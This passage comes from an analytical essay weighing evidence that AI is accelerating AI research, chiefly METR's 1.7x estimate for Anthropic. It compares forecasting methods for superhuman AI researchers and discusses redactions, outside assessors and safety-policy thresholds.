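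A strict filter also treats the measurement as exact. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7x and a 96% chance that the speedup is 1.2x. Suppose also that an assessment like METR's would produce an estimate near 1.7x in 60% of cases if the true speedup were 1.7x, and in 10% of cases if it were 1.2x. After seeing an estimate near 1.7x, the forecaster should give 1.7x a 20% chance. A filter that keeps only the 1.7x runs sets that chance to 100%.

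That calculation uses the model's 4%, which may be wrong. A forecaster who had doubted the model enough to start at 20% would end at 60%. The authors had reason to doubt it, because they had already found errors in both of their timeline models. A result this surprising should lower confidence in both the measurement and the model, but the filtered run treats the measurement as fully reliable and keeps the model's structure.

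Lifland and colleagues did not rely on the filter alone. They compared it with several simpler calculations:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating research uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| A small model of Davidson's | sometime in 2027 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
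| Extrapolating self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about research, keeps improving at the recent rate. It gives July or September, depending on whether the forecaster allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The filtered model gives an earlier date, partly because it includes further acceleration and partly because its runs usually start with AI having better taste. In the median surviving run, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

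Each extra ECI point now seems to raise AI's uplift to software research by a larger factor than it used to. For the ECI-based method, the group assumed that this factor would keep growing linearly. This gives December 2027 if the self-reported uplift figures are right, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier. Davidson's model applies only if progress in software alone can keep accelerating, in which case it predicts superintelligence in about a year.

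Most of the methods in the table therefore give a date in 2027 even without the filter. But the methods share many of their inputs, and several rely on what Anthropic reports about itself. The mid-2028 date comes from staff estimates of the kind that METR distrusts. METR thinks these may be too optimistic, but also that extrapolating them with a steady exponential may be too cautious.

### What had the model got wrong?

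The group looked for parameter values and equation changes that would have made 1.7x less surprising. One of its leading candidates was how the model treats coding when AI is close to being an AC. The group called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

This is hard partly because many different faults could have produced the same result. In the model, if software again accounts for half of progress, an overall pace of 1.7 means that research taste multiplied by the pace of experiments is about 2.4 times what it would be without AI. AI could have doubled the pace of experiments and improved the company's taste by a factor of 1.2, or the other way round.

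Those explanations imply different dates. AI may still be a long way from choosing research directions as well as the best people if most of the gain comes from faster experiments, but it is probably much closer if most of the gain comes from taste. METR's staff saw records and interviews that might help distinguish the explanations, but the public learned only the total speed-up and a guess at AI's share. The public can tell from the total that the August model was probably wrong, but not how to fix it.

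The statement that AI mostly assists people is weak evidence against the taste explanation. The early P-Zero Research results on Claude Opus 5 support that explanation.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters should look at how AI performs on companies' own work. In September, OpenAI published monthly success rates for its AI on research tasks of different lengths. It updated them in November with a longer series, and Google published a similar chart for a single period.

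On those tasks, the 80% time horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, meaning AI succeeded 80% of the time on work that would take a person that long. (Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.) Forecasters often convert ECI scores into time horizons by assuming the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. That method gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high.

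Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Its human times come from generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave gaps of about 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. At four months per doubling, those gaps would amount to only seven or eight months of progress.

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or the *AI 2027* curve implied. If so, the gap is widening, and a fixed delay can't account for it. But the measurement may understate growth, because people tend to give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, which lowers its success rate at any given task length. A company could remove this effect by running each new model on a fixed sample of old tasks.

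Anthropic's main public measure of automation, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, gives a different impression. It rates AI research work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates on large parts of the task, but none was at AL5.

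Extrapolating this index takes as much judgement as extrapolating the time horizon. If the February figure is taken as 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through them reaches 92% in February 2027. Neither extrapolation shows when AI will be able to work without supervision, as a SAR would have to, because the index has no past growth at AL5 to extrapolate.

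These measures are compatible. A supervised agent can lead a long project by doing many short pieces while a person catches the mistakes, which could speed up research considerably. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against the group's 2027 dates for a SAR than against METR's estimate of the present speed-up. It also comes from OpenAI and Google, while METR looked only at Anthropic, so differences between the companies may explain some of the discrepancy.

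He also questions how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the speed-up, but did not determine AI's share. METR has ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, so both findings can be true.

### Was the surprise avoidable?

Mowshowitz agreed that progress was accelerating but was not very surprised. He changed his views only slightly, and thought that anyone who changed theirs a lot had misjudged the situation earlier. Companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its document for Claude Opus 5.5.

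He has a point about the group's August forecast, which gave little weight to what the companies were saying. But other well-informed people were surprised too. He notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x during the year. They had good reason to discount the companies' claims, since METR's first trial had found that developers badly overestimated how much AI helped them. A result is also easier to call obvious once someone independent has measured it. Nobody can tell how surprised forecasters should have been unless they wrote down a probability for this result beforehand.

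Cotra, by contrast, called the report the most important update about AI risk in the past couple of years. She thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

### Evidence that outsiders can't inspect

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

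ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He promised that Anthropic would publish a report with its own analysis in the coming weeks.

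Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer but was willing to accept them to get a report at all. He suggested that Congress should see the full version.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a training method that a rival could copy. It is less convincing for information that only shows how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than other causes, although METR says that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing secrets. Outsiders can't judge how much of the missing evidence describes methods a rival could copy.

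Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for this quantity. According to Cotra, the policy defines AI-driven progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the research. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

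This is close to the opening section's plan to act once a measurement reaches a set level, but the people who need to coordinate have already interpreted the measurement differently. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shortly before METR's reports came out, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the criterion for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

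According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. The private version put the central estimate just below 2, but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording would have led readers to expect the threshold to be further away than the company itself did.

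Even with full access, a threshold of 2 would be hard to apply to an estimate of 1.9 with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A better rule would specify in advance who measures the speed, which models count, and what happens when the interval includes the threshold. For example, the company could start the precautions once an outside assessor thinks there is a 25% chance that the speed has reached 2. The parties could then follow the rule without agreeing on the exact speed.

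They would still have to trust the assessor. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. People who already trusted METR had good reason to change their forecasts. Someone who thinks AI forecasters and AI companies are all making the same mistake has learned much less, because they can't look for that mistake in the evidence. Letting a sceptic choose one of the reviewers would help. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it had opponents examine each other's arguments.

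Access may also improve. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a separate arrangement from October, under which six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. They can publish assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. Repeating the same measurement under these terms every few months would show outsiders a trend, even if they could not check every figure behind it.

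The next few measurements should also help settle the disagreement about causes. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic later, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year, or 15 points in six months. If AI's contribution is compounding, they should rise faster. For example, if the rate climbed steadily to twice its present level over those six months, scores would rise by about 22 points. Outsiders could look for much of that difference in Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's models, but only after the models were released. The filtered model can be tested even sooner, because half of its surviving runs have a SAR by February 2027.
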